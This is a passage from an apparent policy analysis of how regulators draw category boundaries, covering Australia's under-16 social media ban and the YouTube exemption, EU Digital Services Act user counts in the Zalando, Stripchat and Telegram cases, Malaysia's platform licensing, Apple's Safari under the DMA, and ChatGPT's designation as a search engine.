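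If ministers have that research and still leave the definition alone, it will be harder to blame the Act for their reluctance. If they add a test without a user threshold and it survives a legal challenge, that will show that the 2023 amendment had already given them the power to do so. The government must review the whole regime between two and five years after its key provisions take effect, and Baroness Jones told peers that ministers would consider updating the categories if they had become outdated.

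Ofcom's reasoning on Wikipedia would be just as informative. If Ofcom decided that tools used only by moderators are not recommenders, other platforms can rely on the same interpretation, and the category has narrowed without an amendment. If it relied on facts peculiar to Wikipedia, other platforms cannot use the decision, and it could be reversed when Wikimedia adds a feature.

A House of Lords committee is examining how the Act has worked, and is hearing from people who want Ofcom to have more freedom. Smith (2026), a lawyer who has long criticised the Act's design, argues against giving Ofcom too much freedom in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*. He thinks people should be able to tell in advance what a law requires of them, and he expects the Act's drafters to swing repeatedly between flexible and detailed rules. The government once estimated that the Act as a whole covered 25,000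 British providers, 80 per cent of them with fewer than ten staff.

If Parliament had allowed individual judgements, as Johnson said it could have, a regulator could have put a suicide forum in Category 1 and left Wikipedia out. But it would have been much harder for a small site to know whether it would be added. For now, ministers are adding a new category instead of changing this one. They plan to ban under-16s from social media. A minister said the ban would cover platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. The Culture Secretary has already suggested that it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging.

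## Whether lobbying narrows or widens a category: YouTube and Australia's minimum age

Australia already has the kind of ban that Britain is planning. Since 10 December 2025, age-restricted social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for those that don't. The prediction that frontier AI definitions will cover less over time assumes that companies mostly lobby for narrower categories. Australia is a good test of that assumption because companies there lobbied in both directions, and officials have since released many of their letters. The government promised to exclude YouTube but later included it. It also excluded two classes of service that it had not originally planned to exclude.

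### A broad definition and a power to exclude

The Australian Parliament passed the ban on 29 November 2024 and defined the services it covers in section 63C of the Online Safety Act. The definition adapts the Act's older definition of a social media service, but requires social interaction to be only a significant purpose rather than the sole or primary one, which brings in services that do several things at once. Section 63C also lets the communications minister exclude services by making rules (Australian Government, *Explanatory Statement, Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025*, 2025). The minister must first ask the eSafety Commissioner for advice and take it into account.

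Parliament had little time to settle who should be covered. The Australian Parliament's *Views on the bill* reports that almost everyone who wrote to the Senate committee examining the bill complained about the very short consultation. The decision and the lobbying over it then moved to the minister.

The Department of Infrastructure, which also handles communications, has released papers on the rules under freedom of information law. They include a draft brief to the minister, *Online Safety (Age Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025 (draft Rules)*, and a discussion paper in which officials wrote that the definition "casts a wide net". The discussion paper also explains that the ban applies to accounts and not to viewing because a wider ban could have hurt Australian businesses that use social media to reach customers. Under-16s can therefore still watch YouTube without logging in,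 whether or not it is in the category.

### The promise to YouTube and the campaign against it

Michelle Rowland, then the communications minister, promised in November 2024 to exempt YouTube from the minimum age. She also promised exemptions for messaging, online games, and health and education apps, but YouTube was the only service she planned to exempt by name.

On 7 January 2025, before the consultation opened, Meta objected in a letter to the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, who later released it. Meta pointed out that the definition was broad enough to cover both YouTube and Snapchat, although the minister had publicly suggested that both would be left out. It had recently introduced Instagram Teen Accounts, which have extra protections, and asked why it should have to switch them off in Australia while YouTube stayed open to the same children. Meta also cited eSafety's own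 research, in which 72 per cent of Australians aged 12 to 17 used YouTube in 2020, compared with 57 per cent for Instagram.

The department consulted from 14 February to 21 March 2025. It approached 104 stakeholders, held 34 individual meetings and six roundtables, and received 38 written responses. Most people supported the draft rules apart from the YouTube exemption. TikTok told officials the exemption would be like "banning soft drinks but exempting Coca-Cola".

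In its written submission, TikTok called the exemption a "sweetheart deal" and argued that its own video feed, Instagram's Reels and YouTube's Shorts were virtually indistinguishable. The draft rules already excluded services whose main purpose was education, so YouTube would not need its own exemption if it were mainly educational. The department had also relied on research from 2021, which TikTok said was older than the Australian launch of Shorts. TikTok expected the exemption to attract adults too, since people who didn't want to prove their age to other platforms could use YouTube.

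On 14 April TikTok wrote to the department again. YouTube was promoting a tool that copied TikTok videos to Shorts, so a child who could not have a TikTok account would be able to see the same videos on YouTube.

Snap hoped that Snapchat would be exempt too, and described it as primarily a messaging app. The department had indicated that Snapchat's Stories (posts that last for 24 hours) and its location-sharing map took it outside the messaging exclusion. Snap replied that prominent messaging apps due for exclusion had equivalent features, and asked for the same standard to apply to all of them. It saw no reason to give any named company special treatment.

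Besides YouTube's competitors, parents, child-development experts and civil society groups opposed the exemption, and young people questioned it because it would cover Shorts. In the draft brief, officials told Rowland that they also had concerns. They still advised her to keep the exemption in the draft rules until eSafety gave formal advice, because dropping it early might add to criticism that the rules lacked "evidentiary rigour".

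### The reversal

Anika Wells had replaced Rowland by June 2025. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety Statement correcting mistaken claims re YouTube*, Wells asked for the formal advice on 12 June, received it on 19 June and published it on 23 June.

Inman Grant's first recommendation in the eSafety Commissioner's *Advice to the Minister for Communications* (2025) was to remove YouTube from the list of exemptions. YouTube had infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, much like the services the ban was meant to cover. She also objected to exempting any service by name, because the company could change the service after it was exempted. She preferred to exclude classes of service that met set criteria. She acknowledged a drawback, since some of YouTube's protections for children, such as accounts supervised by parents, only work when a child is logged in.

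Google replied the next day with *eSafety's advice ignores Australian families, teachers, broad community sentiment* (Lord, 2025), which described YouTube as a video sharing platform "with a library of free, high-quality content" that people increasingly watch on television screens. Lord, a policy manager at YouTube, cited a survey in which 84 per cent of Australian teachers used YouTube in the classroom at least monthly. In the government's research, 85 per cent of children and 68.5 per cent of parents said that YouTube was appropriate for those aged 15 and under. She added that Parliament had passed the law on the understanding that YouTube would be exempt.

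The comparison with a library fits someone who looks up a video and watches it on television, but it describes Shorts poorly. The teachers' survey doesn't help Google much either, since a teacher with an account can still play videos in class under the ban. Lord's point about Parliament is stronger, because members voted for the law after the government announced the exemption, and a minister could then drop the exemption without another vote. Parliament can disallow a minister's rules, but that would only have removed the exclusions for everyone else, without restoring YouTube's.

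Wells signed the Australian Government's *Online Safety (Age‑Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025) on 29 July. The next day, Albanese and Wells's *Albanese Government protecting kids from social media harms* announced that the ban would cover YouTube. Officials had already drafted rules without an exemption for YouTube by 23 June, the day Wells published the advice. Under their draft explanatory statement, a video platform with a wide range of content would be unlikely to count as educational just because it included tutorials, which also closed the route that TikTok had mentioned.

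### The 37 per cent figure

Inman Grant's advice cites eSafety's survey of children, in which 37 per cent of those who had ever seen or heard potentially harmful content online said that their most recent or impactful experience of it was on YouTube. This figure is easy to misread as the share of children who had seen harmful content on YouTube. The advice doesn't give the size of the group that had seen or heard such content. If it were 60 per cent of all the children surveyed, for example, the 37 per cent would amount to about 22 per cent of all the children surveyed.

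The figure also partly reflects YouTube's popularity. In the same survey, 76 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 had used it, significantly more than had used TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat. A platform that children use more will come up more often when they describe a recent experience, even if an hour on it is no riskier than an hour elsewhere. A fair comparison would need a rate per user or per hour, and the advice gives neither. The same problem affects its finding that 21 per cent of the children who had seen online hate named YouTube.

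The survey is still relevant because the law aims to reduce harm to children overall, and a very popular platform can account for a lot of harm even if the risk to each user is moderate. The 37 per cent figure is good evidence that YouTube is one of the main places where Australian children come across such content, though it does little to show that YouTube is more dangerous than TikTok.

Google had the most reason to attack the survey, but Lord didn't mention the figure in her reply. She criticised Inman Grant for ignoring evidence from teachers and parents. That evidence is about whether people find YouTube useful and suitable, not how often children see something harmful there.

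### How much the rivals achieved

YouTube's competitors got the result they wanted, but the released papers don't show that they caused it. TikTok sent Inman Grant a copy of its submission on 4 March, more than three months before her advice. Both TikTok and Inman Grant warned that an exempt service could change, and both preferred criteria that any service could meet. She could easily have reached the same view on her own, and the parents and experts who objected had no commercial interest in the outcome. Part of the officials' reasoning is blacked out in the released copy of the draft brief, including material withheld as legal advice.

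The competitors' clearest contribution was the argument about competition, since nobody else had as much reason to make it. Officials recorded "significant competition issues" as the industry's main objection and listed competition among the themes in the draft explanatory statement.

Meta, Snap and TikTok had much less success, and Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok all ended up in the category. The exclusion for games also stayed, although Meta had questioned it, citing eSafety's finding that 40 per cent of gamers aged 8 to 12 and 44 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 had had a negative experience while gaming in the past year.

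### The services that stayed out

While YouTube was losing its exemption, the list of excluded classes was getting longer. During the consultation, stakeholders asked for exclusions for product review services and professional development services, and officials added both. They also extended the messaging exclusion to voice and video calls. The draft of 23 June lists eight classes. Six of them depend on a service's sole or primary purpose:

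- messaging, email, and voice or video calls
- playing online games with other users
- sharing information about products or services
- professional networking or development
- education
- health

The other two cover services with a significant purpose of connecting schools with students and families, or healthcare providers with patients. They are easier to qualify for because the purpose doesn't have to be the main one. eSafety's staff asked the department to explain the difference.

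Officials argued that including review sites and professional networks would do little for children but would affect the privacy of many adults, whose ages the sites would have to check. Albanese and Wells justified all the exclusions by saying that these services did less of the harm associated with social media or that other laws already covered them.

Inman Grant was less sure that the classes were safe. A third of the children in eSafety's survey said their most recent or impactful experience of cyberbullying was on a communication platform, and a quarter said it was while gaming. Some games and messaging apps also use notifications, rewards and disappearing posts to keep people coming back. She didn't ask the minister to put these services in the category, partly because eSafety has other powers to deal with bullying and grooming. But she suggested a later reform under which an excluded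 service with risky features would also need effective safeguards.

She also warned about "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that services might describe themselves in whatever way kept them out of the ban. Google's app store listed X under "Social" in March 2025 but under "News & Magazines" by June. Snapchat was a "Photo and Video" app on Apple's store and a "Communication" app on Google's. She did not suggest in her advice that either company had chosen its label to avoid the ban.

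Officials responded by judging a service mainly by how people use it. Under their draft explanatory statement, a video platform would not count as a messaging service just because it added a messaging function, and an excluded service that changed fundamentally could lose its exclusion. The government put off deciding whether to require safeguards until a review of the law, which must take place within two years of the ban taking effect.

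### The 2026 condition on features

The government returned to features sooner than that. Section 4A of the rules, which took effect on 26 March 2026, added the condition that a service have a recommender or at least one of the three listed features that users must log in to reach.

According to Gascoyne and colleagues, the explanatory statement for the amendment gives its purpose as targeting services deliberately designed to keep users engaged. It ties the definition to the features most closely associated with harm to children. Inman Grant's reasoning in 2025 was similar, but she had proposed safeguards for services with risky features, while the government, in section 4A, made those features a condition of being in the category.

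The government may have had another motive for the amendment. By March 2026 it was defending the ban in court, and a law that targets harmful features is easier to justify as proportionate than one that covers any service with a social purpose. This is an inference from the dates, and the stated purpose would also explain the amendment.

eSafety's list of ten platforms didn't change because the condition is easy to meet. One qualifying feature is enough. The ten are Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, and a large commercial platform rarely has none of the features. Reddit, for instance, lets account holders vote on posts, which looks like the kind of feedback that the rules describe.

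The amendment is more likely to benefit smaller services. A hobby forum with a significant social purpose could now fall outside the category if it lists posts by date and has no likes, endless feed or expiring posts. Services not on eSafety's list assess themselves, so some may have decided they are no longer covered without anyone else knowing. The unchanged list of ten services is therefore weak evidence of how much the amendment narrowed the category.

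### Reddit in the High Court

Reddit challenged the law in the High Court, Australia's highest court, on 12 December 2025, two days after the ban began. It asked the court to declare the law invalid or, failing that, to rule that the law didn't cover Reddit.

Crivellaro's *Reddit calls on High Court to slip social media ban* reports the argument that Reddit "facilitates knowledge sharing from one user to other users". Reddit said its users rarely interact because they are interested in each other as people, and that in most cases they don't know who the other users are. It also contrasted itself with sites where users become friends, post photos of themselves or organise events, according to The Nightly's *US online chat forum Reddit launches High Court challenge*.

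Reddit's argument depends on what makes an interaction social. If the word implies a personal relationship, Reddit has a reasonable case as a forum of anonymous strangers. If a conversation about a shared interest is enough, it is hard to see how Reddit could fall outside the definition, because conversation only has to be a significant purpose of the site and users mostly comment on each other's posts. The law professor Luke Beck (2025) doubted that the High Court would accept Reddit's argument. TechSpot's *Reddit tells Australian court it isn't a social media site* (2026) concluded that Reddit would probably be covered under the tests eSafety has published.

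The High Court may never decide that point. On 29 July 2026, in *Reddit, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Australia & Anor* (2026), Chief Justice Gageler referred agreed questions to the Full Court. The court's page for *Case No. S166/2025* lists only one issue, which is whether the law is wholly or partly invalid because it impermissibly burdens the freedom of political communication that Australian courts find implied in the constitution. Reddit's barrister Jackson Wherrett had already said that if the law survived, Reddit could take the question of definition to the Federal Court.

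Seven judges heard the case on 3 and 4 November 2026, together with a challenge from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). In April the government had accepted that the ban burdens political communication but argued that it was proportionate (Sinha, *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*, 2026). At the hearing it called the ban a "modest" step to reduce harm (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026). On 3 December the court's page for the companion case, *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*, still listed no judgment.

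Perry Herzfeld, who also represented Reddit, told the judges that if the government was worried about particular features, "it should regulate the features", which he said it had not done. Section 4A only partly meets his objection. It uses features to decide which services are in the category, but a platform in the category must keep out under-16s and can leave its feed unchanged for everyone else. The only direct incentive to change the design is that a service could leave the category by removing all the listed features.

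### Which way the pressure goes

The Australian record suggests that whether a company lobbies to narrow or widen a category depends on what it can hope to gain. TikTok could not plausibly claim to be a game or a messaging service, so its best option was to have YouTube covered too. YouTube's named exemption also gave TikTok an easy complaint, because officials had to explain why two similar products should have different rules.

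Excluding a whole class of service, such as messaging apps, attracts less opposition of this kind because it treats direct competitors alike. New York's exemption for universities doing AI research is similar, since universities sell little that competes with the large developers' models. The complaints come from companies at the edge of a class, such as Snap, which competes with messaging apps but was not excluded with them because of its features.

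This explanation fits the YouTube case, but so does the simpler one that the competitors succeeded only where the regulator already agreed with them. Inman Grant wanted YouTube covered and accepted the exclusions for games and messaging, and the government followed her on all three. Meta's complaint about games and Snap's about messaging both failed.

The competitors may also have overestimated the value of an exemption. TikTok's warning that YouTube would have a monopoly over under-16s depended on the ban keeping them off other platforms. Government research published in March 2026 found that seven in ten underage children still held accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, and by June the government was considering a stronger law. If being in the category continued to have so little effect, companies would have less reason to fight over the next exemption, although they would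 still care about the cost of age checks.

Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the regulator and the competitors disagreed. If competitors overturned an exemption that eSafety supported, that would be strong evidence that their lobbying can widen a category by itself. If the government dropped an exemption because of eSafety's objections alone, the competitors would seem to have mattered less in the YouTube decision. The coming review could produce either result, because it will consider whether excluded services should also have to meet safety criteria. Releasing the consultation papers on section 4A would also help, because they should show whether companies asked for the narrower definition or officials proposed it.

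## Whether companies control the numbers that classify them: user counts in the EU and Malaysia

The companies that lobbied over Australia's ban had to persuade a minister. Companies may be able to avoid the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act less visibly, because that tier depends on a count of users and each service produces its own count, much as AI developers add up their own training compute. A service that reports a figure below the threshold may have lost users, chosen a defensible method that gives a low number, or published a number it knew to be wrong, and outsiders can have trouble telling which.

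### How the count works

Article 24 of the Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly "active recipients" in the Union at least once every six months. The threshold for the top tier is 45 million. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* explains that the published figure is an average over the previous six months, so one busy month has little effect on it. Anyone who posts on a platform counts as an active recipient, as does anyone who sees others' posts there, even without an account.

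A service that reports more than 45 million users enters the tier only when the Commission designates it, and the extra duties start four months later. ChatGPT's reported count had been well over the threshold for months before its designation.

The Commission also does not have to accept a company's figure. Article 33(4), quoted by the General Court (2025) in a case brought by TikTok, lets it use the reported data, further information it demands from the company, or "any other information available". The Commission must end a designation if the count stays below 45 million for an uninterrupted year.

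The Act also lets the Commission set a common counting method, but by August 2026 it had not set one for designations. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, warned that the lack of a common method could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross the threshold. For now, each company chooses how to count visitors without accounts, people with two devices and people who leave within seconds. Some publish no exact number. The photo library Pexels, for example, states only that its average for January to June 2026 was below 45 million.

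### Zalando and the shoppers nobody could separate

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform under the Act, because Zalando publishes other people's information only there.

In early 2023 Zalando reported about 83.3 million monthly visitors but argued that only about 30 million should count, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). It calculated the lower figure by applying its partners' share of sales value to its visitor count. The Commission used the full 83 million and designated the site in April 2023.

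The General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, ruled for the Commission in September 2025 (case T-348/23). A sales figure could not establish the number of users, because the Act counts people who see third-party information whether or not they buy anything.

The two measures can be far apart. By Zalando's method, partners' goods made up roughly 37 per cent of sales. Suppose that the same share of the product pages people open show a partner's product, and that each page a visitor opens is an independent draw. A visitor who opens n product pages in a month then has a 1 − 0.63^n chance of seeing at least one partner product.

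| Product pages opened in a month | Share of visitors who see a partner's product | Visitors who count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 31 million |
| 2 | 60% | 50 million |
| 3 | 75% | 62 million |
| 5 | 90% | 75 million |

Zalando's figure is right only if a typical visitor opens a single product page each month. At two pages, the count is over the 45 million threshold. This calculation assumes that visitors choose pages at random. Real shoppers choose less randomly, and someone who looks at only one brand might never see a partner's product. But to get below the threshold, Zalando needed more than 38 million visitors every month who saw no partner products.

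Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen its partners' information from those who had not, so the General Court allowed the Commission to treat all of them as having seen it. CJEU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains why Zalando could not separate them. Where Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site had one page for it, with the same pictures and text, and the customer learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

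So missing data counts against the company. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the judgment makes the provider responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't underestimate its users. Zalando was free to count only the visitors exposed to its partners' goods if it had a sound way to do so. Under this rule, a company gains nothing by failing to collect data that would put it over the threshold. But Zalando could lawfully lower its count by moving its partners' goods into a separate part of the shop and counting only the people who go there, which would also change what its customers see.

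Zalando complained that other companies counted users differently. The court replied, in effect, that those companies might be breaking the rules, and that the differences did not make the rules defective.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. One of its six grounds is that the General Court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). This argument is serious because the Commission is imposing the duties, yet it never showed that 45 million people had seen a partner's product. But only Zalando could have produced that evidence, and the way it designed its pages made producing it impossible. The appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according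 to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Amazon instead attacked the legality of the threshold, relying on rights such as the freedom to conduct a business. It had itself reported more than 45 million users (Pingen 2025, in *GC*). The General Court dismissed the case (T-367/23) in November 2025. Amazon has appealed and the Commission has cross-appealed. The case shows little about counting, except that a company that cannot plausibly dispute its number will look for another argument.

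### Stripchat and the visits that ended quickly

The Commission also rejected the count reported for Stripchat, an adult site. Its owner, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly EU users, but the Commission estimated about 62 million and designated the site in December 2023. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that, according to the Commission, Technius had artificially lowered its count by leaving out "bounce" visits, in which a person arrives and leaves almost at once.

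The Act's definition of a user depends on exposure, and a person who lands on a site by accident can see other people's content before closing the window. There is a case for leaving such visitors out of the count, since they are not users in the ordinary sense, but on 14 October 2026 the General Court accepted the Commission's method and dismissed the action (T-134/24).

By then Stripchat had been out of the tier for more than a year, because the Commission had dropped its designation in May 2025. Punto Informatico overlooks this when it concludes that the site must now meet the stricter duties. The court still found that Technius had an interest in the case, according to the judgment's headings as reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). One likely reason is that the company could still be held responsible for its conduct during the months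 it spent in the tier.

The removal seems to reflect a real loss of users, since the Commission had rejected the company's way of counting and is unlikely to have adopted it later. But to leave in May 2025, Stripchat had to have been below 45 million users since about May 2024, so it would have had to lose more than a quarter of its 62 million users within roughly a year of the period the Commission had measured. That is possible, but the Commission may also have obtained better data in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fall was real without its later figures.

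### Telegram's missing number

Among well-known services, Telegram comes closest to an example of staying just under the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. In February 2024 it reported 41 million. When the next figure was due that August, it gave no number, but said that the parts of Telegram that might qualify as online platforms had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users.

The narrower wording has a legal basis. The Act's definition of an online platform excludes private messaging but can include public channels, so a person who uses Telegram only to write to relatives should not count. The Commission drew the same distinction when it designated WhatsApp based only on its Channels feature.

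A company whose total had passed 45 million would also write this. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, put its worldwide audience at 900 million in March 2024 and a billion a year later, a rise of about 11 per cent. If the European audience had grown at the same rate from 41 million, it would have reached about 45.6 million. This estimate is rough at best, since Telegram may have grown faster elsewhere, and the worldwide figure includes people who never open a channel.

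The Financial Times reported in August 2024 that the Commission was checking whether Telegram had understated its EU user numbers. The Commission has published no estimate, and Telegram was not among the 28 services it had designated by the end of August 2026. The lack of a designation after two years suggests that the Commission found no proof or gave the matter little priority, but it doesn't show that Telegram's figure was right.

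### When the Commission does the counting

The Commission has counted the users of every designated service itself to set the yearly fees that these services pay towards the cost of supervision. Each service pays in proportion to its active recipients, and the fees came to 58.2 million euros in 2024, according to Euronews (2025). Because the total depends on the Commission's costs, a service that reports too few users shifts part of the bill to the others. If two services with 100 million users each shared the whole cost, they would pay half each. If one of them reported 80 million, its share would fall to 44 per cent and the other's would rise to 56 per cent, leaving aside the cap on individual fees.

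When it set the fees for 2023, the Commission decided it could not reliably compare the reported figures. Companies had used different methods and data sources, and some had claimed confidentiality. It instead used data from SensorTower and Similarweb, two firms that estimate app and web traffic, and applied one method to every service.

TikTok (T-58/24) and Meta (T-55/24) challenged the Commission's fee decisions in court. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures, and asked for more information if it doubted them. The General Court held that the Commission was entitled to doubt the reported figures and to use a common method. But it annulled both decisions on 10 September 2025 because the Commission had set out that method in an annex to each decision. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act,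 a form of secondary legislation that national experts, the European Parliament and the Council can scrutinise.

The Commission's lawyers had argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would be counter-productive, because officials might have to update it every year as estimating techniques improved. The judges were not persuaded, noting that the Act allows delegated acts precisely because markets and technology change.

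A week earlier, in Zalando's case, the same court had held that the user test was clear enough to apply without a delegated act. On 9 September, A&L Goodbody wrote that this had arguably reduced the pressure on the Commission to adopt one. The next day's rulings restored that pressure. The rulings are compatible. A company must count sensibly even without an official method, but if the Commission wants a general method for setting fees, it must adopt one through the proper procedure. The court also said that "active recipient" must mean the same thing throughout the Act, so a method written for fees would presumably govern designations too.

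The court left the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgment becomes final, so that the Commission would not have to refund money it had already spent. It did not rule on whether the traffic firms' estimates were accurate. Brandstätter described the fee disputes as still under way in August 2026.

### Malaysia's answer to an unanswered letter

Malaysia set a similar threshold, but some companies did not apply for the licence it required. From 1 January 2025, social media and messaging services with at least 8 million users in the country, a little under a quarter of its population, had to apply for a licence. On that date the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, reported that TikTok and WeChat had licences and that Telegram's application was nearly complete. X had not applied, saying it had fewer than 8 million Malaysian users, a claim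 the regulator said it was reviewing. Google had not applied for YouTube either, but it objected to how the licensing rules classified video-sharing services.

A year later, on 1 January 2026, the law began treating any such service with 8 million or more users as licensed, whether or not its owner had applied. A company in Google's position can therefore no longer stay unlicensed by not applying. The change does less to resolve X's objection, because someone still has to establish how many users a service has. A deeming rule helps a regulator that already has a credible count. Without such a count, the company's own figure remains the starting point, and the regulator never published a figure that contradicted X's.

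The European Commission has always been able to designate a service whose owner has reported nothing, so it never had the Malaysian problem. Like Malaysia, it still has difficulty finding out how many people use a service, because it relies on data that the service holds.

### Three Safaris

A company can also lower its user count by dividing the service being counted. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of large technology companies, applies to "gatekeepers". For each of their main services, it sets a threshold for users, again 45 million a month, and another for business customers. In 2023 Apple told the Commission that Safari was three web browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds.

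The Commission treated Safari as one browser because people use it for the same purpose on every device. Apple's own advertising, which used the words "Same Safari. Different device.", weakened the company's case.

Article 13 of that Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service in order to get round the thresholds. The words "in order to" would require the Commission to show why a company had split a service. Apple had offered separate versions of Safari for more than a decade before the law existed, so it had plainly not created them to avoid the thresholds, but had described an old product in a new way. The Commission didn't need to prove a motive, because it could decide for itself what counted as one service. An EU court upheld Apple's gatekeeper status in July 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digital Markets Act*.

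This law explicitly presumes that a company meeting the numerical thresholds is a gatekeeper, and the company has to rebut that presumption. In October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, an adviser to the Court of Justice, considered how strong the rebuttal must be in a case brought by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that he required a "high degree of plausibility", while ByteDance had wanted mere doubt to be enough. His opinion does not bind the court.

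### What the record can prove

The EU cases contain good evidence of disagreement over method. Zalando argued publicly for the smaller number but also gave the Commission the larger one, 83 million, which a company trying to hide its size would not have done. The court found its method wrong but did not find the company dishonest.

Proving deliberate undercounting would require evidence of what a company knew, such as an internal document with a higher figure than the published one. No such document has surfaced in these cases. The Commission's accusation against Technius comes closest, but a company could leave out short visits because it honestly holds a convenient view of what counts as a user. Some companies have also reported numbers that only just put them in the tier. Roblox declared 46.6 million users, though a slightly stricter count might have kept it out.

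This evidence is biased, however, because companies sue when the Commission has rejected their figures. A company whose low figure goes unchallenged stays out of the tier and has nothing to sue about, so the court record contains only failed attempts to stay out. Telegram is the only prominent company that may have succeeded.

The Court of Justice's ruling on Zalando's appeal will settle who has the burden of proof when users can't be separated. If Zalando wins on that ground, the Commission will need its own evidence of exposure, and a company with poor records will be in a stronger position than it is now. The challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos, which Peers listed as pending in October 2026, may also clarify the rules.

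The Commission could find out whether the choice of counting method has kept services below the threshold by adopting a common method and requiring every service to recalculate its past figures. If several services that had reported "below 45 million" turned out to be above it for the same months, their counting methods had kept them out. If almost none did, the freedom to choose a method has mattered less than its critics fear. To find out whether any company undercounted on purpose, the Commission would have to compare the published counts with what the same companies told their advertisers and investors. It can already require a company to explain how it reached its number, and Telegram's explanation would be the obvious one to publish.

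## How regulators classify a product the law did not foresee: ChatGPT as a search engine

By late 2025 ChatGPT had enough European users for the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, but it was unclear whether it counted as an online platform, an online search engine or neither. Legislators had finished the Act in 2022, just before OpenAI released the chatbot. A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas search engines had traditionally listed links to pages that other people wrote.

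### Searching without a list of links

Under Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act, a search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and that returns related information "in any format". The definition doesn't mention links or rankings. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi argue in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) that ChatGPT therefore qualifies when it reads websites and summarises them. They also cite the Commission's decision in December 2025 to fine X 120 million euros, which took a "functional approach" to the word "provider" and looked past formal labels. When they wrote, no court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

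*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about ChatGPT's web search. ChatGPT can't search every website, because some publishers block OpenAI's crawlers. Neither can Google, which by the paper's figures indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and the words "in principle" allow for such gaps. The paper also relies on Recital 119 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that legislators added in 2024. It says that a search engine could take the form of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer. A recital isn't binding on its own, but this one shows that the EU's legislators had accepted the wider reading before the Commission applied it.

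The weakest part of Lorente and Gardhouse's case is their claim that ChatGPT's many answers from training alone should also count as search. They argue that the user still gets information on request, and they cite experiments in which language models retrieved some facts in a way that resembles looking them up. But a model that answers from memory searches no websites. An encyclopaedia on a disc can also answer questions on almost any subject, and nobody would call it a search engine for the web. Article 3(q), which defines a search engine's users, also refers to people who see "indexed" information.

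The Verfassungsblog article adds an economic argument, citing research by the firm TollBit that people click through to sources from chatbots 95.7 per cent less often than from traditional search, which threatens the publishers whose work the chatbots summarise. The three writers treat this harm as evidence for reading the definition broadly. But harm can only show why designation would be useful, and the Commission still has to decide whether ChatGPT meets the definition. Designation obliges a service to assess its systemic risks, and the Commission doesn't have to find such risks first. Lorente and Gardhouse's long comparison of ChatGPT's risks with those of social networks therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT meets the definition either.

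### The case for calling it a platform

An online platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. Most ChatGPT conversations don't meet the second condition because nobody else sees them. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and documents. They fit the definition better because users can list them in a public directory that any registered user can search. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs are online platforms in most cases.

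OpenAI's documents support the comparison. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists GPTs separately from ChatGPT and ChatGPT Search, and describes a catalogue of them with a leaderboard of the popular ones. In its first report under the Act, OpenAI explained how it removes GPTs from that catalogue when they break its rules, much as a social network removes posts. But it has not published how many Europeans use custom GPTs, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is near 45 million.

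Another difficulty is that hosting means storing what users provide. Philipp Hacker and two other legal scholars argued in 2023 that a chatbot isn't a host, because the model produces the text and the user only asks for it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this argument for the chatbot's answers, but base their own case on the prompts and custom GPT instructions that users provide.

The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests that the Commission may have wanted to avoid the platform label because platforms have a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users post. If ChatGPT were a platform, OpenAI might argue that its model's answers were third-party material that it merely stored. The Commission gave no such reason in its announcement, and the argument has two weaknesses. A platform designation based on custom GPTs would concern what users wrote, so it wouldn't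 imply anything about the model's answers. And the search label may not avoid the problem, because legislators never specified which kind of intermediary a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is a kind of host, since it stores its users' queries, and hosts have a safe harbour too.

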